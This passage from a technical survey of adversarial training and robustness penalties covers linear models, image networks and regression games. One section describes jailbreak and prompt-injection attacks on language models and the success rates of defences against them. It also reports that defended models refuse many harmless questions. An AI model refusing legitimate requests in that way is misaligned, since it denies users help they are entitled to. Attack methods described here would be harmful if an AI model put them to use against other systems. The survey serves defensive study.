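The summary of the gradient norms depends on the attacker's budget. With per-sample budgets, which correspond to a Wasserstein distance of order infinity, it is the average norm over all inputs. For order 2 it is the root mean square of the norms. For order 1 it is the largest norm, because the attacker uses the whole budget where the loss is steepest.

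If the gradient changes at a limited rate, the error of the approximation is at most proportional to ε². The two-word filter with the logistic loss illustrates this. The example message has a score of 2, a loss of 0.127 and a gradient norm of 0.596. The attacker has a Euclidean budget:

| Budget | True rise in loss | Approximate rise |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.033 | 0.030 |
| 0.1 | 0.074 | 0.060 |
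| 0.5 | 0.847 | 0.298 |

Halving the budget from 0.1 to 0.05 cuts the error to about a quarter. At a budget of 0.5, the approximation misses almost two thirds of the damage. The approximation is always too low when the loss is a convex function of the input, because a tangent to a convex curve lies below it. The norm penalties in the earlier sections overestimate the damage when they are not exact, but the gradient penalty can make a model look safer than it is. This matters for neural networks, where gradient penalties are common.

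Gao and colleagues also extended the exact result for linear models to non-convex losses whose slope approaches its steepest value as the score becomes extreme.

### Classifiers of any shape

A spam filter divides the feature space into a region it blocks and a region it lets through. Bungert, García Trillos and Murray (2021), in *The Geometry of Adversarial Training in Binary Classification*, let the blocked region have any shape and used the 0–1 loss, which is 1 for an error and 0 otherwise. The attacker can move each message by any distance less than ε, and a message counts as an error if any such move would put it on the wrong side of the boundary.

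Picture the blocked region as an island in a sea of legitimate mail, with a strip of width ε along each side of the coast. Spam in the sea and legitimate mail on the island are errors already. The attacker can create new errors only from messages that are on the correct side and close to the coast, namely spam in the strip on land and legitimate mail in the strip of sea. Therefore

error under attack = ordinary error + share of mail that is spam in the land strip + share of mail that is legitimate in the sea strip.

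If the filter misclassifies 3 percent of all mail, and the two strips along its decision boundary contain a further 1.5 and 2 percent, the error rate under attack is 6.5 percent. The amount of mail in a narrow strip is roughly the strip's width times the length of the boundary, weighted by how densely the mail lies there. Bungert and colleagues therefore write the last two terms of this sum as ε times a perimeter. The equation is exact for every ε and every way of measuring distance.

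The penalty discourages ragged boundaries and small isolated regions. Suppose a filter has a tiny hole in the blocked region around a single legitimate message. The hole corrects one ordinary error, but the attacker can push that message out of the hole and push nearby spam into it. Under attack, the filter would do at least as well without the hole. Where there is no mail, the boundary can have any shape without a penalty. The penalty therefore gives no protection against the malware authors in Russu's thesis if they can move further than ε, because they escaped through empty regions far from all training data.

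The example message is 0.4 from the two-word filter's boundary, so with ε = 0.5 it lies in the strip. If the learner doubles w and b, the boundary does not move, but the norm penalty doubles. Large weights alone therefore do not make the filter easier to attack when only errors are counted. They matter in the support vector machine theorem because the hinge loss depends on the scale of the scores.

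Bungert and colleagues also found an exact convex version of the problem. The learner replaces the yes-or-no region with a function u(x) between 0 and 1. The new penalty adds up how far the attacker can raise u around legitimate mail and lower it around spam. Thresholding the best function gives a best region. This is consistent with the finding that minimising errors is NP-hard for linear classifiers, because u can be any function, and restricting the learner to straight boundaries destroys the convexity.

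That freedom limits the practical use of the result. If every spam message in the training set is at least 2ε from every legitimate one, a filter can block everything within ε of known spam and have no training errors, even under attack. It would let through any new spam unlike the old. The learner therefore needs either the true distribution or some restriction on the boundary. Computing the penalty for a complicated boundary also means finding which messages are within ε of it, which is the attacker's search problem. The equation explains what adversarial training does, but unlike a norm penalty, it does not reduce the computation needed for training.

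The perimeter also breaks ties between filters with the same ordinary error. Where spam and legitimate mail are equally likely, either label gives the same ordinary error, so many filters can be optimal. *Gamma-convergence of a nonlocal perimeter arising in adversarial machine learning* (2022) shows that, under certain conditions, as ε shrinks to zero, the robust classifiers approach the one with the shortest weighted boundary among those with the lowest ordinary error.

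### More features than examples

Security data often have far more features than training examples, and here robust training and penalties can behave differently. When features outnumber examples in regression, many sets of weights usually fit the training data perfectly. Ribeiro and colleagues proved in 2023 that robust training yields the perfect fit with the smallest dual norm for every budget up to a threshold. Ridge regression and the lasso approach such a fit only as their penalties shrink to zero.

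A single example with input length 1 and target 1 shows how robust training differs from ridge regression. Predicting p requires weights of length p, so robust training with attack budget ε minimises (|1 − p| + εp)². For p between 0 and 1, the expression inside the brackets is 1 − (1 − ε)p, which falls as p rises whenever ε is less than 1. The best prediction is therefore exactly 1 for any budget below 1, and it jumps to 0 for any budget above 1. Ridge regression with penalty strength λ predicts 1/(1 + λ), which changes gradually. In simulations with 60 examples and 200 features, the sudden change occurred at the calculated threshold. Below the threshold, doubling the budget may not change the model at all. Ribeiro and colleagues also found that the best training budget was not always the one the attacker used in the test.

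The choice of norm matters more as the number of features grows. With 10,000 equal weights, an attacker who can change every feature by ε can shift the prediction 100 times as far as one limited to a total Euclidean change of ε. Ribeiro and colleagues' bound on the damage grows with the square root of the number of features when the learner minimises the Euclidean length of the weights and the attacker can change every feature. When the learner's norm matched the attacker's, adding features made the perfect fit more robust in several of their examples.

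In *On the Geometry of Regularization in Adversarial Training*, Vilucchio, Tsilivis and colleagues (2024) examined the choice of norm for classification when the learner trains against an attacker and also adds a separate penalty. They derived exact formulas for the classifier's performance in the limit of high-dimensional data, for several kinds of attack and penalty. When data are scarce, the choice of penalty matters more as the attacker's changes become larger. Identifying the kind of attack before choosing a penalty therefore helps most when the learner has few examples and the attacker is strong. With plenty of data or a weak attacker, the usual squared-length penalty may do almost as well.

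### Exact and approximate penalties

Each loss in the table is an average over the training examples, except where a root is shown. A per-sample budget ε limits the change to each example, while a shared budget limits an average of the changes.

| Model and loss | Budget | Penalty | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear classifier, hinge loss | Shared, whole messages | ε‖w‖\* | Exact if the data are not separable, otherwise an upper bound |
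| Linear classifier, hinge loss | Per-sample | ε‖w‖\* | Upper bound |
| Linear classifier, hinge or logistic loss | Wasserstein, order 1, fixed labels | ε‖w‖\* | Exact if inputs can move anywhere |
| Linear regression, absolute error | Per-sample | ε‖w‖\* | Exact |
| Linear regression, root of the average squared error | Per-sample | ε‖w‖\* | Upper bound |
| Linear regression, root of the average squared error | Wasserstein, order 2, fixed targets | ε‖w‖\* | Exact |
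| Any model with a smooth loss | Per-sample | ε × average gradient norm | Small-budget approximation |
| Classifier of any shape, 0–1 loss | Per-sample | ε × weighted perimeter | Exact, but hard to compute |

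## Neural networks: adversarial training and gradient penalties, 2014–2026

For a linear classifier, a formula based on the dual norm gives the attacker's best change. A neural network has no such formula, and finding its worst input exactly is NP-hard, so researchers had to approximate the attacker. Some use adversarial training, in which they run a short search for a damaging change to each training example and train on the changed examples. Others skip the search and penalise the network if its loss rises steeply around the training examples.

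### From one gradient step to many

Early experiments had shown that changes too small for people to notice could make image classifiers fail. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) traced this weakness to the large number of pixels. If a score is linear in n pixels whose weights have an average size of m, changing every pixel by ε can move the score by εmn. Even a small image of a handwritten digit has 784 pixels whose effects can add up. They argued that networks also behave almost linearly under such small changes, so the gradient of the loss with respect to the input gives the direction in which to move each pixel. Their attacker moves every pixel by ε in a single step.

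For logistic regression this one-step attack is exact, and the worst loss is

log(1 + exp(ε‖w‖₁ − y(w·x + b))),

where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute weights. The norm is inside the loss, as it was for support vector machines with per-sample budgets, so it matters little for examples that the classifier gets right with confidence. An ordinary weight penalty never fades in this way, and in networks it worked badly. On MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits with pixel values from 0 to 1, Goodfellow and colleagues had good results from adversarial training with ε = 0.25. When they instead penalised the absolute weights of the first layer, a coefficient of just 0.0025 left the network with more than 5 percent errors on its own training data. Smaller coefficients allowed training to succeed but brought no benefit.

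Their version of adversarial training averages the loss on each original image with the loss on its altered copy, and it recomputes the copies as the network changes. The error rate on attacked digits fell from 89.4 to 17.9 percent. Training on random noise of the same size left it at 86 to 90 percent, because random changes to many pixels mostly cancel out. But the test used the same one-step attack as the training, so it gives little evidence of how the network would perform against an attacker who takes more than one step.

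Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote the task as robust optimisation with a per-sample budget:

min over θ of the average of max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y),

where θ stands for the network's weights. Their attacker starts from a random point within the budget and takes several smaller gradient steps, returning to the permitted region whenever a step leaves it. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, they let each colour value change by up to 8 on a scale from 0 to 255 and trained with seven steps. The network classified 87.3 percent of unaltered photographs correctly. Its accuracy was 56.1 percent under a one-step attack, 50.0 percent under seven steps and 45.8 percent under twenty. Any such figure is only an upper limit on the accuracy against the worst possible change.

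To see how much a longer search might raise the loss, Mądry and colleagues ran the attack from 100,000 random starting points on each of several images. The searches ended in many different places, but the final losses were nearly the same, without outliers. The researchers conjectured that no attacker who relies on gradients would do much better. This is encouraging evidence about typical images, though it cannot rule out a rare input with a much higher loss.

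The zero-sum form also simplifies the learner's problem. In Brückner and Scheffer's Stackelberg game, the learner had to work out how the attacker's response would shift with the weights. Here it can ignore that shift, because small adjustments to the attacker's best δ cannot raise the loss to first order. The learner can therefore treat the altered input as fixed and take an ordinary gradient step on the weights. Danskin's theorem justifies this for smooth losses and exact maxima. ReLU networks attacked by a short search satisfy neither condition, but the loss on attacked examples still fell steadily in the experiments.

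Adversarial training needed a larger network than ordinary training. A small network that could classify ordinary digits gave every image the same label when trained against the multi-step attack. A boundary that keeps a whole box around each image on the correct side has to be more complicated than one that only separates the images.

### What the search costs

Each step of ordinary training takes one forward pass through the network to compute the loss and one backward pass to compute the gradient. Each attack step needs another such pair, so adversarial training with K attack steps takes about K + 1 times as much computation. That is about twice as much for a one-step attack, 8 times for the seven steps that Mądry and colleagues used on CIFAR-10, and 41 times for the forty they used on MNIST.

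Actual running times come close to this count. In *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients*, Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba (2024) timed training on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in a thousand classes. With three attack steps, each batch took 2.94 seconds instead of 0.75, or 3.9 times as long. A full training run took about a week on eight graphics processors, even though they started from a pretrained network.

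### A penalty on the input gradient

The surrogate is Gao and colleagues' approximation for small budgets. If g is the gradient of the loss L with respect to the input x, a small change δ raises the loss by about g·δ, which is at most ε times the dual norm of g. The approximate worst loss is therefore

L(x) + ε‖g‖\*.

For a linear classifier, the gradient g is a multiple of w, which is why the earlier penalties depended only on the weights. In a network, g varies with the input, so the learner has to compute it for each example. If the attacker can change each pixel by up to ε, the dual norm is the sum of the absolute values of g's entries. To first order, the loss under Goodfellow and colleagues' attack equals this penalised loss, so one-step adversarial training and a gradient penalty are nearly the same method when ε is small.

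The error of the approximation depends on curvature, the rate at which the gradient changes. If the curvature is at most M in every direction and the budget is Euclidean, the approximation is wrong by at most ½Mε². Two networks with one-dimensional inputs show how much this can matter. Both have a loss of 0.1 at the training input, and the attacker can move the input by up to 0.1:

| Loss after a change of δ | Slope at the training input | Curvature | Penalty | True rise in loss |
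|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 + 2δ + ½δ² | 2 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.205 |
| 0.1 + 50δ² | 0 | 100 | 0 | 0.5 |

The penalty estimates the damage from an attack almost exactly for the nearly straight loss, but misses it entirely for the curved one. A learner who trains with the penalty will prefer the curved loss, even though an attacker can do more than twice as much damage there.

### Gradients that hide the danger

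The curved loss also makes the network appear robust in a careless test, because an attacker who starts at the training input finds a slope of zero and no direction in which to move. This is called gradient masking, where the gradient no longer points to the damaging changes even though they still work. An attacker who starts 0.01 away finds a slope of 1 and can follow it to a higher loss. An attacker can also find a damaging change on a different network and try it on this one, which requires no gradient from the defended network.

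Transferred attacks exposed gradient masking in one-step adversarial training. According to the survey *Adversarial Examples* (2017), networks trained this way resisted attacks computed from their own gradients better than attacks transferred from other networks. Without masking, the opposite should happen, because knowledge of the network can only help the attacker.

One-step training can go wrong in a related way. Suppose the loss is 0.1 at the training input, rises to 0.6 halfway to the limit and falls back to 0.1 at the limit. The one-step attacker always jumps the full distance, so it lands beyond the peak, where the loss is no higher than at the start. Training therefore doesn't penalise the peak, and a multi-step attacker will find it. Mądry and colleagues observed that with large budgets, networks with one-step training had no resistance to multi-step attacks. With small budgets,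 the loss was often close to linear, and the one-step attack was good enough to train against.

The failure often comes suddenly. Robustness to multi-step attacks collapses during training while accuracy against the one-step attack stays high, which researchers call catastrophic overfitting. Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is Better than Free*, countered it by starting the single step from a random point. Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, found that a random start was not always enough and added a penalty that grows when the gradients at an input and at a random nearby point differ in direction. This penalty can detect the peak in the example above because the slope is positive before it and negative after it.

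Other penalties target curvature. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness via Curvature Regularization, and Vice Versa*, observed that adversarial training makes the loss much straighter around the training inputs. They tried to produce the same effect directly by penalising the change in gradient between an input and a point a short distance away. For the curved loss in the table, the gradients at 0 and 0.01 are 0 and 1, so the curvature is 100. Qin and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization*, penalised the largest gap between the loss and its linear approximation within the budget. Finding this gap is again an inner problem, but a few steps were enough, and training was faster than with a full attack. Both groups reported robustness comparable to that of adversarial training.

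### Gradient penalties in practice

Drucker and LeCun proposed penalising input gradients in 1992, to improve accuracy on new data. Lyu, Huang and Liang (2015), in *A Unified Gradient Regularization Family for Adversarial Examples*, derived a family of such penalties from a robust formulation. Networks with these penalties were at first awkward to train, because training requires the derivative of the input gradient with respect to the weights. *Unifying Adversarial Training Algorithms with Flexible Deep Data Gradient Regularization* (2016) describes earlier researchers' approximations, such as penalising each layer of the network separately, and gives an efficient procedure for computing the exact derivative.

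Ross and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Improving the Adversarial Robustness and Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*, found that networks trained with a gradient penalty resisted attacks transferred from all the other networks in their tests. Gradient masking cannot explain this resistance, because a transferred attack does not use the defended network's gradient. This result does not show how well the penalty works against an attacker who knows the network, and for years gradient penalties did poorly against such attackers on large image datasets.

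Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues identified the networks' ReLU units as a likely reason. The slope of a ReLU jumps from 0 to 1 at zero, so a tiny change in the weights can make the input gradient jump too, which makes training unreliable. In ResNet-50, a standard image network, they compared ReLUs with GELUs, which have a similar shape but bend smoothly. With the gradient penalty, accuracy under attack was 6.8 percent for ReLUs and 30.0 percent for GELUs. With adversarial training, the figures were 31.6 and 32.6 percent.

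Their main test used a Swin Transformer, a more recent type of image network that already has smooth components. They evaluated it with AutoAttack, a standard collection of attacks that includes some for attackers who cannot see the network's gradients, which makes masking less likely to go unnoticed. The accuracy figures are in percent, and each limit applies to every colour value separately:

| Training | No attack | Limit 1/255 | Limit 2/255 | Limit 4/255 | Time per batch |
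|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.75 s |
| Gradient penalty | 77.8 | 72.0 | 66.2 | 51.6 | 1.85 s |
| Adversarial, three steps | 77.2 | 72.5 | 67.4 | 56.1 | 2.94 s |

At the largest limit, the penalty achieved 92 percent of the robust accuracy of adversarial training in 63 percent of the time, without showing the network any altered images. The gap between the two methods was 0.4 points at the smallest limit, 1.2 at twice that limit and 4.5 at four times. The gap grew roughly as an error proportional to ε² would, although the comparison is not entirely fair because the adversarial version trained only against the largest limit. A stronger penalty raised accuracy at the largest limit to 52.5 percent but lowered accuracy on unaltered images by about 1.5 points.

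Adversarial training also shrinks input gradients without an explicit penalty. The average gradient norm was about 3,900 in an ordinary Swin Transformer and 37 in an adversarially trained one. But gradient size is apparently not all that matters. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues also trained a network to concentrate its gradients on the edges of objects, without penalising gradient size, and it classified 35 percent of images correctly at the largest limit.

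### A high enough price on changes

Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi (2018), in *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training*, made the inner problem easy in another way. Instead of limiting the attacker's change, they put a price on it, much as Brückner and Scheffer had done with ρ, but kept the game zero-sum. For each training input x, the attacker solves

max over x′ of L(x′) − (γ/2)‖x′ − x‖².

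If the curvature of the loss never exceeds M and the penalty weight γ is greater than M, the penalised loss curves downwards in every direction. It therefore has a single peak, which gradient steps reach quickly from any starting point. The loss must be smooth, which rules out ReLUs.

The method also guarantees an upper bound on the average loss under attack. If the attacker's average squared change is at most B, the average penalty is at most γB/2, so the average loss is at most the average penalised maximum plus γB/2. With γ = 101 and B = 0.01, the curved loss from the earlier table has a penalised maximum of 0.1, because the penalty outweighs any gain from moving. The bound is 0.1 + 0.505 = 0.605, close to the true worst loss of 0.6. For the nearly straight loss, the attacker moves by 0.02 and the bound is 0.625, about twice the true worst loss of 0.305.

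The penalty on the attacker's changes must therefore be large enough for the most curved part of the loss, and the same penalty applies everywhere else. Where the loss is nearly straight, the attacker would move 0.1 under a penalty of 21 but only 0.02 under a penalty of 101. The inner problem is reliably easy only against attackers who make small changes, unless training also makes the network smoother. This guarantee is hardest to use for large budgets, where the simpler penalties are also least accurate.

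### Language models and changes to embeddings

A large language model reads a prompt as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Developers train such models to refuse harmful requests, and a jailbreak is a prompt that gets the harmful answer anyway. The attacker's inner problem is now a search over text. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about 10⁹⁰ ways to add 20 tokens to a prompt. Gradients give only rough guidance in this search because a token can't be changed by a small amount.

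Mazeika and colleagues built this search into training in 2024 with a method called R2D2. Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, counted 2,565 forward and 5 backward passes for each of its attacks. They moved the attack to the model's embeddings instead. A model first turns every token into a list of numbers, its embedding, and does all further computation on those lists. The attacker in training may shift each token's embedding by a small distance, typically 5 to 10 percent of an average embedding's length, and can follow the gradient as with images. The learner then solves

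min over θ of the average of { log p(harmful reply | x + δ) − log p(refusal | x + δ) } − the average of log p(good reply | harmless prompt),

where x + δ stands for the shifted embeddings and δ is the shift that makes the harmful reply most likely. Without the last term, the model may learn to refuse everything. The game is not quite zero-sum, because the attacker only wants the harmful reply, while the learner also cares about the wording of the refusal and about harmless prompts.

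With ten steps, the attack takes 10 forward and 10 backward passes, 128.5 times fewer than the search over tokens. For a full training run, Xhonneux and colleagues put the reduction in computation at a factor of 299. That figure matches a second version of their method, which penalises departures from the original model and so needs no harmless prompts. One weight update took 3.2 seconds instead of 1,568, but used a quarter as many examples. A single attack step gave comparable robustness, with a slightly worse effect on the model's usefulness.

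The shifted embeddings used in training generally do not correspond to any text, so an attacker could not type them. Kernel classifiers had a similar mismatch, but their resistance to changes in the feature space implied resistance to smaller changes in the input. Resistance to shifted embeddings gives no such guarantee for text, because replacing one word with another usually moves its embedding much further than the permitted shift, and an attacker can also lengthen the prompt. Whether the protection carries over to text therefore has to be tested experimentally.

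In the first experiments, Xhonneux and colleagues trained five small models, with 2 to 7 billion parameters, and tested them with three kinds of text attack on 40 harmful requests. Resistance improved on average for every model, and one version of Microsoft's Phi-3-mini withstood all the attacks. An automated attack that rewrites the request succeeded on 10 percent of requests against their version of Zephyr, compared with 40 percent against the R2D2 version. Training on the same data without shifted embeddings did not help, so the improvement depended on including the attack in training. The paper also reports a correlation of 0.99 between resistance to embedding attacks and resistance to one kind of text attack, but its p-value of 0.0075 is what only four data points would give.

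### How far the protection carries over to text

Wider tests gave less favourable results. *MixAT* (2025) counts a request as broken if at least one of several attacks gets a harmful answer, which is closer to how a determined attacker would act. By this measure, attacks broke 67.5 to 92.5 percent of requests to models trained only on shifted embeddings. Protection varied by attack. On the 14-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5, adding an optimised string of tokens worked for 5 percent of requests, but repeatedly rewriting the request worked for 72.5 percent.

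The method that gives the paper its name rewords the harmful requests in half of the training batches and then shifts the embeddings of the reworded versions. The other batches use the original requests. Rewording lets the embedding search start from points that real text can reach. The share of harmful requests on which an attack succeeded fell to between 7.5 and 25 percent, and the rewording added little to the cost of training. Adding optimised token strings to a tenth of the training mix improved protection further but raised the cost of a run on Zephyr from $11 to about $80.

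Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs*, then tested the same methods with an attack that none of them had trained on. A diffusion language model, which can propose likely prompts for a given answer, supplied natural-sounding requests. The table shows the percentage of requests that at least one attack broke in each set of tests:

| Model and tests | Shifted embeddings only | MixAT with token strings | Hu and colleagues' method |
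|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B, *MixAT* | 82.5 | 15 | – |
| Llama3-8B, Hu and colleagues | 88 | 77 | 36 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, *MixAT* | 92.5 | 5 | – |
| Qwen2.5-14B, Hu and colleagues | 93 | 75 | 18 |

The two papers used different requests and automated judges, but those differences do not explain the jump in the middle column. In Hu and colleagues' tests, no older attack succeeded on more than 5 percent of requests to the MixAT models, so the new attack alone accounts for the 77 and 75 percent.

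Hu and colleagues explain the result by separating two sources of error. A learner may fail to find the worst change near a training example, or the training examples may not cover the kinds of request people make. A better inner search fixes only the first. Xu and colleagues' bound for support vector machines similarly adds the share of test messages with no training message nearby to the worst-case training loss. Hu and colleagues' method therefore trains on many new prompts from the diffusion model and shifts their embeddings. Both parts were necessary. With new prompts but no shifts, attackers still broke 88 percent of requests on Llama3-8B. The figures of 36 and 18 percent probably make the method look stronger than it is, because the same process supplied both the training prompts and the most successful test attack.

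#### A theory, and a penalty on the embeddings

Fu and Wang (2026), in *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory*, offered a mathematical reason why some protection carries over. They analysed a simplified linear transformer that sees N solved regression examples and predicts the answer to another. An attacker may alter the last M of the examples by up to ρ each. If the model trained against embedding shifts of size ε, its expected error under this attack is at most on the order of

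(1 + Mρ²/N²) · Σᵢ σᵢ⁴ / (σₘᵢₙ⁴ + ε⁴) + a constant,

where the σᵢ measure how strongly the embedding step stretches inputs in different directions and σₘᵢₙ is the smallest of them. A larger ε in training lowers the bound on damage from changes to the input itself. But the constant remains however large ε is, and the σᵢ come from the trained model, so they may change with ε too. The result makes the transfer plausible without indicating how strong it should be in a real language model.

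The formula also suggests that the σᵢ should be neither very large nor very small, so Fu and Wang added a penalty on their variance. They measured usefulness by how often a judge preferred a model's answers to those of an older model. Plain embedding training cut this rate from 77 to 37 percent for Vicuna, while training with the penalty kept it at 65 percent but gave slightly weaker protection. For Llama-3.1, the rate was 46 percent without the penalty and 30 percent with it. Even the improvements are hard to credit to the penalty, because Fu and Wang also cut the attack's weight in the training objective to a fifth of its former value, which alone could preserve usefulness. Changing the strength of the penalty had little effect.

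Most of these methods make the model less useful. On a set of harmless questions that resemble harmful ones, the undefended Llama3-8B answered 98 percent, the version with embedding training 48 percent and the MixAT version 40 percent. A model that refuses more of everything will also look more robust, so a low attack success rate means little unless the answer rate on harmless questions is reported too.

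#### Giving hard examples more weight

Zhang, Birrell and colleagues (2026), in *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models*, left the embedding attack as it was and added a second adversary, who decides how much each training example counts. The attackers in the distributional models of the previous section moved inputs, whereas this one only reweights them, within a limit r on how far the weights may depart from equality. (The limit uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions.) Duality turns this inner problem into a search for one number. Leaving out a small stabilising term, the worst weighted loss is

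min over λ ≥ 0 of λr + λ log(average of exp(loss/λ)).

If two examples have losses of 1 and 3 and λ is 1, the harder one receives 88 percent of the weight. A large λ makes the weights more equal, and a very small one puts nearly all the weight on the harder example. Computing the weights adds little work because the learner already has the losses.

On Mistral-7B, the average success rate of four kinds of attack fell from 10 percent with plain embedding training to 5.6 percent. On Llama3-8B, one variant cut the rate from 6.25 percent to zero, but the model then answered only 65 percent of simple harmless requests. These tests again used 40 harmful requests, so a few answers can shift the percentages noticeably. Reweighting also cannot help with kinds of request missing from the training set.

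### Back to attacks in text

Language models increasingly work as agents that read emails, websites and documents, where an outsider may have planted instructions. Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) studied defences against such attacks, known as prompt injection, in *SecPO*. Meta-SecAlign, the strongest earlier training-based defence, uses simple simulated injections, without an inner search for stronger ones. Attacks that adapt to the model have succeeded against this defence more than 95 percent of the time.

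Chen and colleagues therefore trained their model against injections found by searching over text. For each training example, another language model proposes injections, the model being trained responds, and a judge scores the result, with up to 240 attempts. To make the search efficient, they run its stages in parallel across a batch. On AgentDojo, a set of realistic tasks for agents, an attacker with 800 attempts per task succeeded in 8.8 percent of cases against the resulting 27-billion-parameter model, compared with 78.8 percent against Meta-SecAlign. The model's scores on nine tests of ordinary usefulness did not noticeably decline.

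Part of the gain came from correcting a regulariser. To preserve general abilities, Meta-SecAlign's training objective penalises the new model for departing from the undefended one. But the undefended model tends to follow injected instructions, so on prompts that contain them the penalty encourages the behaviour that training is meant to remove. Chen and colleagues kept the penalty but compared the new model's response to the injected prompt with the undefended model's response to the same prompt without the injection. This cut the attack success rate by a further factor of 2.4 to 4.6 compared with the old objective.

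Chen and colleagues also released the injections their search had produced, so that other developers can train on them without running the search. In their tests, training on these injections lowered attack success by a factor of 2.5 to 22.5. A fixed collection does not adapt to the model being trained, and results in *MixAT* suggest how much this can weaken the defence. When the team prepared all the attacks in advance on the undefended model, the share of requests on which an attack succeeded rose from 12.5 to 25 percent on Zephyr and from 25 to 52.5 percent on Llama3-8B.

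## Least-squares games that can be solved exactly, 2020–2026

Adversarial training and gradient penalties only approximate the attacker's best move. Stackelberg games are NP-hard to solve in general, but *Optimal Learning from Verified Training Data* (Bishop, Gerding and Tran-Thanh, 2020) showed that in one such game, based on linear regression with squared errors, the learner can calculate the attacker's best move exactly and then find the best possible weights. The attackers are people who want a particular prediction, such as health insurance customers who give false details to get a lower quote. Later work cut the computing time enough to solve problems with tens of thousands of features.

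### A prediction halfway to the attacker's target

Each training example has an input x, a true label y and a target z, which is the prediction that the attacker would like. The learner commits to weights w. The attacker sees them and chooses the altered input x′ that minimises

(w·x′ − z)² + γ‖x′ − x‖²,

where γ sets the cost of editing. The learner wants the sum of (w·x′ − y)² over all training examples to be as small as possible.

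At the attacker's minimum, the slope is zero:

(w·x′ − z)w + γ(x′ − x) = 0.

The best change therefore lies along w, as in Brückner and Scheffer's game. Their logistic loss gave an equation with no explicit solution, but this one is linear. Call the new prediction p and write α for ‖w‖²/γ. Multiplying the equation by w and dividing by γ gives p = w·x + α(z − p), so

p = (w·x + αz)/(1 + α).

The prediction after the attack is a weighted average of the original prediction and the attacker's target. If the score is 2, the target is 0 and α is 1, the prediction after the attack is (2 + 0)/2 = 1. The two-word filter with w = (3, 4) and b = −5 gives these values for the example message when γ = 25, with b included in the score. The attacker changes the word frequencies by (−0.12, −0.16). If the learner doubles w and b, the original score rises to 4, but α also rises to 4, so the attacked score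 falls to 0.8. With larger weights, the attacker can move the prediction by the same amount with a smaller change in word frequencies.

The learner can now put this average into its own objective and solve

min over w of Σᵢ ( (w·xᵢ + αzᵢ)/(1 + α) − yᵢ )², with α = ‖w‖²/γ.

The problem no longer contains the attacker's optimisation. With only one learner, the matrix inverse that complicated Tong and colleagues' regression game reduces to division by 1 + α.

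This single-level problem is still not convex. Take one training example with x = 1, y = 1 and z = 0, and let γ = 1. The attacked prediction is w/(1 + w²), which never exceeds ½. The loss falls from 1 at w = 0 to ¼ at w = 1, then rises and levels off towards 1. A convex function cannot level off after it has started to rise. With many features, a gradient-based method may stop at a local minimum.

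### Why no penalty on the weights does the same job

The attacker's influence depends on ‖w‖², the quantity that ridge regression penalises. But a penalty always adds to the loss, whereas this attacker can reduce it. Suppose the message with a score of 2 is spam with the label 1. Its squared error is 1 before the attack and 0 afterwards, because the attack lowers its score to 1. A spam message with a score of 1 has no error before the attack and a squared error of 0.25 afterwards. The learner therefore benefits from scoring spam above its label.

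Rearranging the objective shows how far to overshoot. For a fixed length of w, α is constant, and the learner minimises

Σᵢ ( w·xᵢ − [yᵢ + α(yᵢ − zᵢ)] )².

This is least squares with each label moved away from the attacker's target. With y = 1, z = 0 and α = 1, the learner should aim for 2. Ridge regression also controls the length of w, but it does not change the labels. The two methods differ most when the attacker wants the correct prediction (z = y). The learner can then make its error as small as it likes by using very large weights, which the ridge penalty would discourage.

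Bishop and colleagues compared the exact solution with ridge regression on the medical costs of 1,338 people. The simulated customers wanted predictions either $100 or $300 below their true costs. The exact solution was at least $45 more accurate on average against the $100 customers when γ was above 0.4, and at least $120 more accurate against the $300 customers when γ was above 0.5. On ratings of 1,599 red wines, where producers wanted a score of at least 8 out of 10, it was more accurate by over a point when γ was above 0.1.

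The insurance results are a weak test of the method. Each customer's target was the true cost minus a fixed amount, so the edits pulled every prediction towards the true cost. When that amount was $100, even ridge regression had a typical error of roughly $100, although the costs ranged from $1,000 to $63,000. Real customers don't know their medical costs that precisely. The comparison probably measures little more than how well each method corrects for a known shift of $100 or $300, which ridge regression cannot do.

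The exact solution also beat a local solver applied to Brückner and Scheffer's formulation, and the local solver's error fluctuated at higher values of γ. In the published NeurIPS reviews of *Optimal Learning from Verified Training Data* (2020), one referee called the local solver's results "suspiciously bad" and asked whether its settings were suitable.

### From thirty semidefinite programs to one

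To find the global minimum, Bishop and colleagues write the loss as a fraction N/D, where D = (1 + α)², and guess a value q for its minimum. If N − qD is negative for some w, the lowest loss is below q, and if it is positive for every w, the lowest loss is above q. In the one-example problem, w = 1 gives N = 1 and D = 4. With q = 0.5, N − qD is 1 − 2 = −1 at that w, so the lowest loss is below 0.5. With q = 0.1, N − qD is positive for every w, so the lowest loss is above 0.1.

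The search starts with the range from 0 to Σyᵢ², which is the loss when all weights are zero. Each step tests the midpoint and discards half of the range. The search takes at most log₂(2Σyᵢ²/ε) steps to find the answer to within a tolerance of ε. If Σyᵢ² is 1,000 and ε is 0.001, the maximum is 21 steps.

Testing a guess is a non-convex problem because α and w must satisfy α = ‖w‖²/γ. Bishop and colleagues remove this constraint with the S-lemma. Under mild conditions, if one quadratic function is nonnegative wherever another equals zero, then adding some multiple λ of the second to the first gives a function that is nonnegative everywhere. A quadratic function has this property exactly when its matrix of coefficients has no negative eigenvalues. The test therefore becomes a semidefinite program, a convex problem with a linear objective and an eigenvalue constraint of this kind. With d features,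 the matrix has d + 2 rows.

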